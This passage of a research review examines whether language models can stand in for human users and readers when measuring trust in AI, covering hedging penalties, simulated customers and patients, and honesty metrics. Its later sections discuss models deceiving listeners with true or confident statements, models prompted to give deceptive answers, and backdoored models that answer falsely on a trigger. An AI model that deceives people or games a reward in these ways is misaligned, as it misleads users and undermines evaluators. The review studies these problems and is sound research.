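Repeating the text accounted for most of the effect, and a second source added little. People also find repeated statements more believable, but nobody has compared the effects of repetition and a second source on them. An evaluator testing the phrase "most doctors agree" could get a large effect by printing the same claim from several doctors and a small one by stating the agreement once. Neither result would show how people respond to a majority. Simulated participants may also exaggerate conformity, as Proma and colleagues found for ratings of political statements.

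Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to resist repetition, which reduced repetition's effect on the model by up to 79%. This improves a model that answers questions but could make it a worse substitute for people, who are affected by repetition.

### The character of the speaker

Authority depends partly on what readers think of the speaker. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with 1,000 people in five scenarios, such as lending money to a business owner or leaving children with a babysitter. The study varied how competent, benevolent and honest the person being trusted seemed.

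Descriptions of a person's traits mostly moved people's and models' responses in the same direction, but the models reacted more strongly. Describing a manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the scores models gave by 3.6 points on average and the scores people gave by 1.6. People's donations to someone's charity had almost no relation to that person's described traits, while every model gave more when it judged the person competent.

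People also let one good impression influence their other judgments, so someone who seemed competent seemed kinder and more honest. The models judged these traits more separately. A simulated reader that separates traits this way could miss side effects of tone, such as warmth making an agent seem more competent.

The models also showed stronger and more consistent demographic biases than people did. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to men than to women. The human study could have missed modest biases, because its 1,000 participants were spread over five scenarios. All the scenarios concern trust in a person's conduct, so the results may not apply to trust in an AI's factual claims.

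### Hedged answers and flattery

Model judges can mark down an answer for hedging even when they have the correct answer in front of them. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), judges saw a question, a reference answer and an AI's answer, and decided whether the AI was right. The researchers added strong or weak markers without changing the facts. Nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, with three people for each type of wording. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with the models' separate results for right and wrong answers combined:

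| Judge | No marker | Strong marker | Weak marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.7 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.6 | 89.2 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.0 | 85.8 | 61.8 |

The study had so few human judges that it could have missed a penalty of a few points, but probably not one as large as Llama's. Some of the weak markers, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", may have led models to treat the answer as a refusal.

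The penalty also affects comparisons between AI systems. Llama 3 (70B) preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. They didn't ask people to make this comparison.

GPT-4o had a reference answer when it marked down hedged answers, whereas the players in *REL-A.I.* had only the wording to rely on. Its penalty is therefore not evidence that it would predict the players' caution.

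There is much less evidence on flattery. *When AI Flatters Too Much* (Hu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, had simulated users aged 18 to 25 discuss self-driving cars and AI in society with either a neutral or a flattering assistant. Both assistants ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The simulated users rated the flattering assistant more trustworthy, but flattery had no significant effect on their trust or opinions.

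This resembles the human results for friendly greetings, which improved impressions of an agent far more than they raised reliance. But a greeting isn't flattery, and a non-significant result doesn't show that flattery had no effect. The only significant difference the simulated users detected between the assistants was how much each validated their views, so the experiment may have tested validation more than flattery in general. Hu tested no human participants and calls the results exploratory.

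### From a model's bias to a prediction about people

Suppose a study shows that a model defers to experts, and an evaluator concludes that the model can predict how far people defer to them. This confuses two quantities. Let

- *h* be the effect of a cue on people
- *m* be its effect on the model's own judgement
- *q* be the effect the model predicts when asked about people.

Bajaj and Tiganj measured *m*. A simulated reader is useful if *q* is close to *h*, but a large *m* does not establish *q* or *h*.

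Matched studies show that *m* can be smaller or larger in size than *h*. When flawed comments were labeled as human-written, *h* was 0.95 points and *m* was close to zero. For hedges on answers with a reference, *m* was about −10 points for GPT-4o and *h* was −0.3. Neither study measured *q*. A model whose own ratings don't change with the "human" label might still correctly predict that people's ratings will.

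There are also reasons to expect errors in *q*. A model playing a person may use its own judgement instead of the person's, as it does in competence leakage, which would move *q* towards *m*. A model asked for a prediction may repeat a well-known psychology finding, such as people's deference to experts, and apply it where the effect is small or absent. Zhang's students would be a good test of this.

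Asking a model which sources it finds credible doesn't reliably show which ones it will follow either. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices between conflicting facts in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the stated preference was significant but in the opposite direction. Wan and colleagues likewise found little relation between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often its answer agreed with that passage over opposing ones. A model's stated preferences are therefore a separate quantity, which may match neither *m* nor *q*.

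An evaluator could measure *q* directly with the comments from Nahar and colleagues, who published their materials and data. One prompt would ask a model for its own rating of each comment, another would ask it to answer as a described person, and a third would ask it for the average rating from people who saw a given label. The evaluator could then compare the effect of the human label under each prompt with the 0.95-point effect found in people. Newer models may have been trained on the published results, so a good score would be more convincing on new comments that a small group of people had also rated under the same labels.

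## Simulated users in longer conversations

In a conversation, a simulated user judges the AI's answers and also chooses what to ask, how much to reveal and when to stop. Each of these choices affects what the AI writes next. In most comparisons, simulated users have been easier for AI systems to deal with than real users, but few of those comparisons measured trust.

### What a conversation adds

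Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much information is lost between a person and an AI system. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some discussed the case with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

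When given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models named one in about 69% of cases. The participants then listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

Participants and models both contributed to the loss. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began by giving incomplete information, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final lists, so picking suggestions at random would have been nearly as good.

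Trust can also change as a conversation goes on. One participant held back information and used it later to test the AI's suggestions. Another justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *REL-A.I.*, people relied more or less on the same moderately worded answer depending on the agent's other answers. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that AI systems with memory adapt to the user, so each side changes in response to the other. An error in one simulated turn, like wrong starting beliefs, can therefore affect every later turn.

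### Building a simulated user

Most simulated users are models given a goal, a persona, the conversation so far and a rule for stopping. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built theirs from 1,000 real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o-mini summarised what each real user had been trying to do, such as write a CV for an accounts assistant job, and the summary became the simulated user's goal. The persona was either "a human user" or a description that suited the goal, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes.

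Before each message, the model received the conversation so far. For GPT models, the researchers swapped the roles in this history so that the chatbot's replies appeared as user messages. These models played the user better this way. After turn 4, the simulated user could end the conversation by producing a special marker. Any conversation still going stopped after turn 10.

Some designs add a planning step. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulating model writes a plan before each message for responding to the AI's last reply and steering towards the next move in the scenario. The plan is not added to the conversation history. To choose the simulating model, the researchers had five experts rate the realism of conversations from six candidates.

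Liu and colleagues object to judging realism one conversation at a time because this can miss patterns across many conversations. A thousand simulated conversations could each look plausible even if none included an impatient user.

### Knowing when to stop

Simulated users rarely leave when real ones would. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a user's first message and the chatbot's reply from WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They then asked the models for the user's next message, if there would be one. Each model continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time. The models predicted endings less well than a rule that ended half the conversations at random, while people who tried the same task did better than that rule.

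Leaving a conversation is one of the clearest ways users can act on distrust. If a simulated user stays after a bad answer when a person might have left, the AI gets an extra chance to recover.

Letting simulated users leave creates a different problem, because the share who trust an AI can then rise without anyone trusting it more. For example, if 60 of 100 users trust it and 30 of the other 40 leave after its next mistake, the share of remaining users who trust it rises from 60% to 86%. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) treats the ability to leave as a requirement for a faithful simulated user, and deals with this problem by tracking changes over time in a fixed group of conversations.

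### Real and simulated messages side by side

Ivey and colleagues also compared the simulated messages with users' real messages on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style, and found a fairly weak match. But 12 people who tried to write the users' next messages did no better than the models except on grammar. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from the difficulty of guessing what a stranger will type next.

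A further analysis of 100,000 conversations found that models imitated users more closely when the user's first message was long, polite and free of typing errors, as the models' own writing tends to be. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, Ivey and colleagues conclude that models simulate only a narrow range of human dialogue. If people who write curt, careless messages also trust AI differently, a simulation will miss that difference.

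When Liu and colleagues compared whole conversations, real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave much more praise and revealed more about their relationships, past actions and plans. More detailed personas made the oversharing worse. With GPT-5.2, they increased the distance between real and simulated users in what they disclosed from 58.0 to 91.5, where 0 would mean no difference.

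The real users had talked to older chatbots, while the simulated ones talked to GPT-4o-mini, so some of the extra praise may have been deserved. The difference in chatbots is less likely to explain the oversharing, which probably affects tests of trust more than the praise does. An AI system makes fewer mistakes when the user volunteers everything relevant, so the simulated user has fewer wrong answers to catch.

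UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came much closer to real users on most measures. But its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations.

### Customers in four countries

τ-bench, a widely used test of AI customer service, relies on simulated customers. Each customer has instructions, such as to return an item, and the AI agent can look up and change records in a shop's database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the required state and the customer has received the required information.

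In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator could easily mistake this gap of nearly 9 points for a real improvement in the agent.

They then replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four of 18 tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, on which the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five runs. The main measure was a calibration error,

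Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. The results for people aged 18 to 34 were:

| Group | Calibration error (points) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
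| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Each group had about 40 people, and if their conversations were independent, chance alone would produce a calibration error of 4 or 5 points even with a perfect simulation.

The gap between the two American dialects is more reliable. Across all ages, the agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people over 55, at nearly 19 points, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

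The choice of tasks fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%, almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English. The averages matched because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but at individual levels of difficulty the simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points. Among all the US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations about tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this pattern would appear with any simulator, since the agent may have failed a task five times in a row by chance.

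The dialect gap also affects how much trust is appropriate, because people should trust an agent less if it fails more often for them. An evaluator who tests the agent with only one kind of simulated customer won't know who those people are.

Conversations with simulated and real customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with each type of customer. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the real ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of the real ones. Simulated conversations would therefore give an evaluator too few cases in which a person misunderstands the task or leaves something out.

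### Cooperative customers and kinder ratings

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on τ-bench, in which 451 people and 31 simulators attempted the same 165 airline and retail tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. (This is a different Zhou from the lead researcher of *REL-A.I.*)

The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The score averages six parts: communication style, how customers give information, how they seek clarification, how they react to problems, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate the conversation. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human did worse than most general-purpose models.

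GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer shows where the differences lay:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. Real customers also used more accusatory language, while simulated ones tended to redirect the conversation politely. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

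In Huang's study of ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, simulated users pushed back against the assistant's false claims far more than real users did. The results likely differ because τ-bench uses invented orders and bookings that a model has no outside knowledge of, which leaves little room for competence leakage.

The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. That willingness is the closest thing to trust that the study measured. However, GPT-5.1 was 0.15 points stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

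People's views of whether the agent succeeded had little relation to the results of τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the check, which can mark a reasonable solution as a failure. But some of these people may have believed an agent that had made a mistake, which would be misplaced trust. Telling the two explanations apart would require a better answer key.

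When the researchers used their findings to prompt GPT-5-mini with a more realistic persona, some features of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also repeated their medical study with GPT-4o playing the participants. They told GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and let it consult the same three AI systems as the real participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, compared with less than 34.5% for real participants. They chose the right health service in 57.3%, compared with less than 44.2% for real participants.

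The simulated patients also varied far less than people did. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of AI system and medical case. In 26 of those combinations, the simulated patients chose the right service either all ten times or never.

The simulation poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult. A 10-point rise in a case's simulated score for choosing the right service was associated with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in the human score. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated. The simulation may still have ordered the cases well for services, since scores that jump between 0% and 100% will produce a shallow slope even if the order is right. The estimates are also very uncertain because there were only ten cases per AI system.

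An evaluator who relied on the simulated patients would still have reached the dangerous conclusion that most people would identify a relevant condition with the AI's help. In fact, people did better without it. The study used models from 2024. Newer ones may give better answers, but people will still have to describe their symptoms and choose among the suggestions.

### Where simulated conversations have worked

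Simulated users have a better record for measuring how an AI system behaves than for predicting how a person would respond. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI systems act as if they were human, for example by claiming to have emotions or a childhood. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four systems, and other models counted instances of 14 such behaviours in the systems' replies.

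Each conversation lasted five turns. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would have missed many of them. The simulated user began with a fixed message and followed rules such as "Keep your messages brief". The researchers also had to tell it not to flatter the AI or agree with it too much.

They then checked the measure with 1,101 people, who each talked for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini. The version that behaved in more human-like ways in the simulations also seemed more human to people, with an average rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for the other. People's written descriptions of the two versions differed in the same direction.

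The simulation's main result also held when the researchers changed the model playing the user or gave it a sceptical or support-seeking persona. The four broad types of behaviour stayed in the same order, although the exact counts changed.

This is good evidence that the test measures something people notice. But the researchers deliberately made the two versions of Gemini very different, so the result doesn't show that the test could rank systems as similar as the four in the main study. The simulated user also only had to draw out the AI's usual behaviour, not decide whether to believe anything.

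*PRISM-X* found a similar split between groups and individuals. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each person based on their profile. The simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as people did, and the strength of their preferences correlated at 0.98 with people's, although comparing only four models is an easy test.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting a particular person's ranking. They averaged 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. People's own rankings scored 0.57 against their separate ratings of the same conversations. When GPT-4o read the person's real conversations instead of holding its own, its score doubled to 0.22, still a weak match.

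### Few comparisons of trust

None of the main comparisons measured trust in both people and simulated users:

| Study | What it measured | Was trust included? |
|---|---|---|
| Ivey and colleagues | Wording of messages, ending the conversation | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Style, feedback, disclosure | No |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Task success, style | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Task success, style, ratings of the agent | No, but willingness to use the agent again is related |
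| Bean and colleagues | Accuracy of medical decisions | Only in a survey of the human participants |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Human-like behaviour and how human the AI seemed | No |
| *PRISM-X* | Preferences between models | No |

*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI assistants in interactive visual worlds, compared people with simulated users who had matching profiles. Among those with high trust in AI, people disagreed with the assistant in 8.7% of cases and simulated users in 9.3%. Among those with low trust, the figures were 30.1% and 36.7%.

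That is a close match, but it rests on only 154 human utterances. The researchers also seem to have sorted people into the two trust groups partly by reviewing their conversations. If so, people who disagreed more were more likely to count as having low trust. Because the simulated users' trust was set in advance, the result shows that a model can act out distrust when told to, but not that it can predict when a person will lose trust.

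Researchers can also simulate only the conversation and ask real people how much they would trust the chatbot. In *CompanionSim* (2026), participants read simulated conversations with AI companions and rated how willing they would be to confide in the chatbot or rely on it for information. However, people who only read a conversation may judge a chatbot differently from people who have talked to it themselves.

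### An explicit model of trust

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) instead writes the rules of trust into the simulator. It simulates people reading search results, some written by AI, rather than people in conversation. The simulated user accepts, checks or discards each result depending on trust in that kind of source, the stakes of the subject and how much effort the user has left. Checking uses up effort, which partly recovers between sessions.

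The program represents trust with two running totals, α for right answers and β for wrong ones, and calculates it as

trust = α / (α + β)

An answer the user has checked adds 1 to either the total for right answers or the total for wrong ones, while an answer accepted without checking adds only 0.3. Suppose both totals start at 1, so trust is 50%. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust is 9/12, or 75%, if the user checked them all. It is 3.4/5, or 68%, if the user checked none but still learned which were wrong.

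Zerhoudi tested the program with 200 simulated users on 85,449 answers written by people and ChatGPT. The average gap between trust and the sources' true accuracy was 0.162, compared with 0.356 when trust couldn't change. The simulated users checked 34.5% of results, or 70.2% when effort was unlimited. Trust was even more accurate among users who accepted everything, with a gap of 0.121, probably because a user who discards an answer unread learns nothing from it.

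The only human data in this test are the written answers and some published research, including surveys, which Zerhoudi used to set values such as the stakes of a medical question. The test used no real person's decisions to accept or check an answer, which Zerhoudi names as the main limitation. The "true accuracy" of each source was also an assumption. The results therefore show that the program works as designed, but they don't show that people behave this way.

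One advantage of an explicit rule is that researchers can test it piece by piece. For example, the two totals don't depend on the order of mistakes, so five mistakes at the start of a series of checked answers lower trust as much as five at the end. An experiment that varied when the mistakes occur could show whether people also ignore order. PA-User would need a larger change to simulate responses to confident wording. It uses hedges only as a clue to how hard it is to tell whether AI wrote a text, so opening an answer with "I'm certain" doesn't increase simulated trust.

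## Using simulated readers to score or train honesty

An AI system can mislead people with a true statement. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer may assume that it also has many bedrooms and visit a house that doesn't suit them. A lie can also leave someone better informed. If a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who falsely calls it big may give the buyer a more accurate idea of the number of bedrooms. Checking whether each sentence is true would miss both effects on the buyer's beliefs.

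Some evaluators therefore measure honesty by what a simulated reader ends up believing. Developers can also use that reader's response as a training reward, and the simulated reader's errors then affect how the AI system talks to everyone.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues call their measure belief misalignment. It starts from a list of facts that matter to the listener, such as whether a house has a garage. Let φᵢ be 1 if statement *i* is true and 0 if it is false, and let *bᵢ* be the listener's belief about it on the same scale. The distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth is

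*d* = Σ |φᵢ − *bᵢ*|

which is just the number of false beliefs when every belief is a yes or a no. If *d*₀ is the distance before the conversation and *dₙ* the distance after the speaker's *n* replies, then

belief misalignment = (*dₙ* − *d*₀) / *n*

A positive score means that the conversation moved the listener away from the truth.

In one of the paper's examples, a house is big, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighbourhood, but has no garage or basement. The buyer first believes it has all five features, so *d*₀ is 2. An honest seller corrects both mistakes. The paper counts three replies, so the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. An older measure adds up all changes in belief regardless of direction, so it counts the corrections as deception and gives this seller a score of 2.0, which is high for the task.

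Another example is meant to show that belief misalignment catches deception by omission, but its numbers don't show this. A charity worker never mentions that the charity lacks a team of staff and has not yet helped 100 children. The donor is wrong about both facts from start to finish, so these errors cancel out in the formula. The published score of 0.25 comes from two other beliefs that changed at the end. According to the model, the donor stopped believing that the charity planned a community kitchen in Kenya, although the conversation was almost entirely about that kitchen. The donor also came to believe that the charity was new and had high administrative costs, although the worker had said nothing about those costs. The score is positive, as it should be for a misleading conversation, but for the wrong reasons. An evaluator who cares about omissions should report *dₙ* as well as the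 change.

To test the measure, 20 people rated 60 dialogues between models for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5, with 15 dialogues for each of four tasks: showing a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over objects. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the older measure and between 0.58 and 0.67 for three measures that score each reply separately. With 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so it is uncertain whether belief misalignment matches the ratings better than the older measure does.

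The raters judged how deceptive the speaker was, not what they came to believe. Their ratings support using belief misalignment to summarize deceptiveness, but they can't show that the simulated listener's beliefs match a person's.

### LACIE and the hidden answer

Two methods from 2024 use a simulated reader to train a model. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, wanted a model to sound confident when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. They worked with a speaker and a listener, both of them language models:

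1. The speaker, Mistral 7B, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Its prompt asked for answers that reflected how confident it was.
2. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong from an answer key.
3. They cut the answer itself out of the text and put a placeholder there.
4. The listener, also Mistral 7B, read what remained. Its prompt began "Pretend you know nothing about the world" and told it to accept answers that sounded confident.
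5. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above the median of 0.66.
6. They paired answers to the same question and marked the better one in each pair.
7. They trained the speaker on 13,785 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

In the step 6 ranking, right answers that the listener accepts tie for first with wrong answers that it rejects. Right answers that it rejects come next, and wrong answers that it accepts come last.

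Step 3 was necessary because instructing the listener to ignore what it knew didn't work on its own. When the same model played both speaker and listener and could see the answers, the listener accepted most of them.

On new questions, the listener could distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better from the trained model's wording. It assigned a higher probability to a random right answer than to a random wrong one 74% of the time, up from 54% before training. Training Mistral on correctness alone raised this to only 58%, so some of the improvement came from training with the listener. The trained model also declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from 1%.

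Five people then judged answers to 100 questions, which the researchers presented as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The table leaves out questions whose answers the judges already knew:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

With a model trained entirely on a simulated listener's reactions, the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 8 percentage points to 40, a large improvement in how well placed the judges' trust was.

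However, the researchers chose judges in a way that favoured this result. Candidates had to make the expected choice on four examples, two plainly confident and two plainly unsure. The researchers also dropped anyone who later failed similar checks. This removed careless workers, but would also have removed people who pay little attention to how confident an answer sounds. Some of the improvement may also come from replies like "I don't know", which give a judge no answer to accept.

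The ranking also rewards confidence in a right answer, whatever its source. Asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model gave its confidence as 100% and its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users might find this rude. More seriously, the models they studied often invented supporting details, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. A right answer with an invented memory would be ranked highest if the memory made the listener accept it.

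### From accepting answers to forecasting them

A paragraph can contain many claims, each with a different degree of certainty, so a single choice to accept or reject the whole paragraph loses information. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had their simulated reader give probabilities instead. They count a model as calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions.

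Their method takes a trivia question with a known answer and has the model write a paragraph on the topic. The simulated reader sees the question and the paragraph, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is

log *f*

where *f* is the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

This reward favours honesty about uncertainty. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time. If its wording leaves the reader 60% sure of that answer, the average reward is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4, or −0.67. If its wording leaves the reader 95% sure, the average falls to −1.23, because the reward is very low in the 40% of cases where the answer is wrong. The average is highest when the reader's confidence matches the chance that the answer is right.

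Band and colleagues first had to teach Llama 2 7B to express uncertainty. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a stronger model summarise them, stating claims more confidently the more often they appeared. They then trained Llama on the summaries.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new text and learns from the reward each text receives. Consulting a large model about every paragraph would have been expensive, so the researchers trained smaller models to imitate the simulated reader. One extracted the possible answers from a paragraph and another assigned their probabilities. The reward was based on these models' outputs, so it was two steps removed from a real person's judgment.

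A model trained this way could learn to exploit flaws in the imitation. To limit this, Band and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Apart from a term that keeps the reader's probabilities adding up to 1, the full reward was

log *f* − β log(π / π₀)

where π is the probability that the model now gives the paragraph, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

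People who read the finished model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from models trained only to be accurate. Their accuracy was similar or better. Results from human and simulated readers matched closely. Tests on science and biomedical questions, which used only simulated readers, gave similar results.

The close match is less impressive than it sounds, because the trained model often stated its confidence as a number. A typical sentence in a biography began "I estimate with 75% confidence that". A reader can interpret this by copying the number, and Band and colleagues themselves argue that such reading isn't a fundamentally hard task. The match is therefore little evidence of how readers interpret phrases like "I think", and even less of whether people would use the answer. Both kinds of reader were also told to ignore what they already knew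 about the topic.

### Training on a listener's beliefs

In 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues extended this kind of training to whole conversations, using belief misalignment to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a house seller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's belief misalignment was 0.11, 77.6% lower than the 0.49 for Meta's standard instruction-following version. Its score for the sales task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40.

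Here the same measure served as both the training target and the test, and no human buyers talked to the trained seller. The result shows that a model can learn to score well on belief misalignment. People may well leave the conversation with fewer false beliefs too, but the result doesn't establish that.

### Belief and commitment

A speaker can defend a claim firmly while thinking it false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate each answer from 0 to 1 on belief, meaning how likely it was to be correct, and commitment, meaning how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. When prompts asked three open models for a false answer that would appear honest, average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while average commitment was between 0.38 and 0.52.

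The researchers then tested whether commitment matters to people. Annotators saw two deceptive answers to the same prompt and chose the one "more likely to influence your own thinking or decision". They chose the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons, which the paper reports as 78%. The 47 exclude 13 comparisons where the answers had equal commitment and four where the annotator found them equally convincing. Counting those four as failures would lower the figure to 73%.

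Only 15 people took part. Each pair had one answer from Qwen3-32B and one from a version the researchers had trained on unethical choices. The two versions may differ in other ways that people find convincing, such as how they explain a recommendation, so the result shows that people tend to favour answers with higher commitment, but not that commitment causes the preference.

The model's reported commitment is also only a rough guide to how confident an answer sounds. In a separate test on 231 answers, its correlation with people's ratings of the answers' confidence was 0.32. Those ratings averaged 7.6 on a ten-point scale, while reported commitment averaged 6.6. An evaluator who used reported commitment in place of a reader's rating would usually underestimate how confident the answer sounds.

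Belief was more useful than commitment for detecting deception. On two sets of scenarios where nobody had asked for a false answer, Qwen reported lower belief for a random deceptive answer than for a random honest one 86% to 88% of the time. The corresponding figure for commitment was 72% to 73%. These figures depend on GPT-5 Nano's labels of which answers were deceptive. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators, but when three other models labelled 600 responses with the same instructions, it agreed with them on only 70% to 82%.

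### A reader that knows too much

Competence leakage can make a simulated reader harder to mislead than the people it represents, so an honesty score may understate the harm. Experiments have shown the leakage itself, both in how models interpret hedges and in LACIE's listener.

The error could be worse in training. Suppose LACIE's listener could see the correct answers and rejected a confidently worded mistake for that reason. The ranking would put that mistake in the best category, as a wrong answer that the listener rejected, and training would make the speaker more likely to produce confident falsehoods. This scenario is hypothetical, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues hid the answers from the listener in their main experiments.

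Hiding the answer works for trivia but not for a paragraph whose purpose is to convey its claims. Another solution is to use facts that the reader can't know, such as whether an invented house has a garage. The nutrition task in Abdulhai and colleagues' study lacks this protection. In one dialogue, the scenario assumes that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy, so the measure counts the patient's doubts about this as a false belief. But a model that knows something about nutrition might attribute such doubts to the patient whatever the nutritionist had said.

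The paper is also inconsistent about which model estimates the listener's beliefs. The main text describes a separate model that has only the listener's information, but the appendix gives the question to the judge, which has also seen the true facts. If the judge made the estimates, it could have credited listeners with knowledge they didn't have.

### A reader with the same blind spots

A simulated reader built on the same model as the system under test, or on a closely related one, may accept that system's mistakes because it makes them too. An evaluator with an answer key will see that the reader accepted wrong answers, but an evaluator without one will miss the mistakes because the reader and the system agree.

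Asad and colleagues examined an extreme case, models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. For two of these models, average reported belief in the false answers was 0.84 and 0.87. In one of them, training had distorted the model's assessment of its answers as well as the answers themselves, and neither belief nor commitment distinguished false answers from correct ones better than chance.

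These models were checking their own answers, and their errors were deliberate. None of these studies measured how much ordinary mistakes shared by two related models distort a simulation of human trust, so that part of the objection is untested here. Using a reader from a different model family is an easy precaution. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained two Llama models with the Mistral listener and got similar improvements, but the training answers always came from Mistral.

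### Wording that works only on the simulated reader

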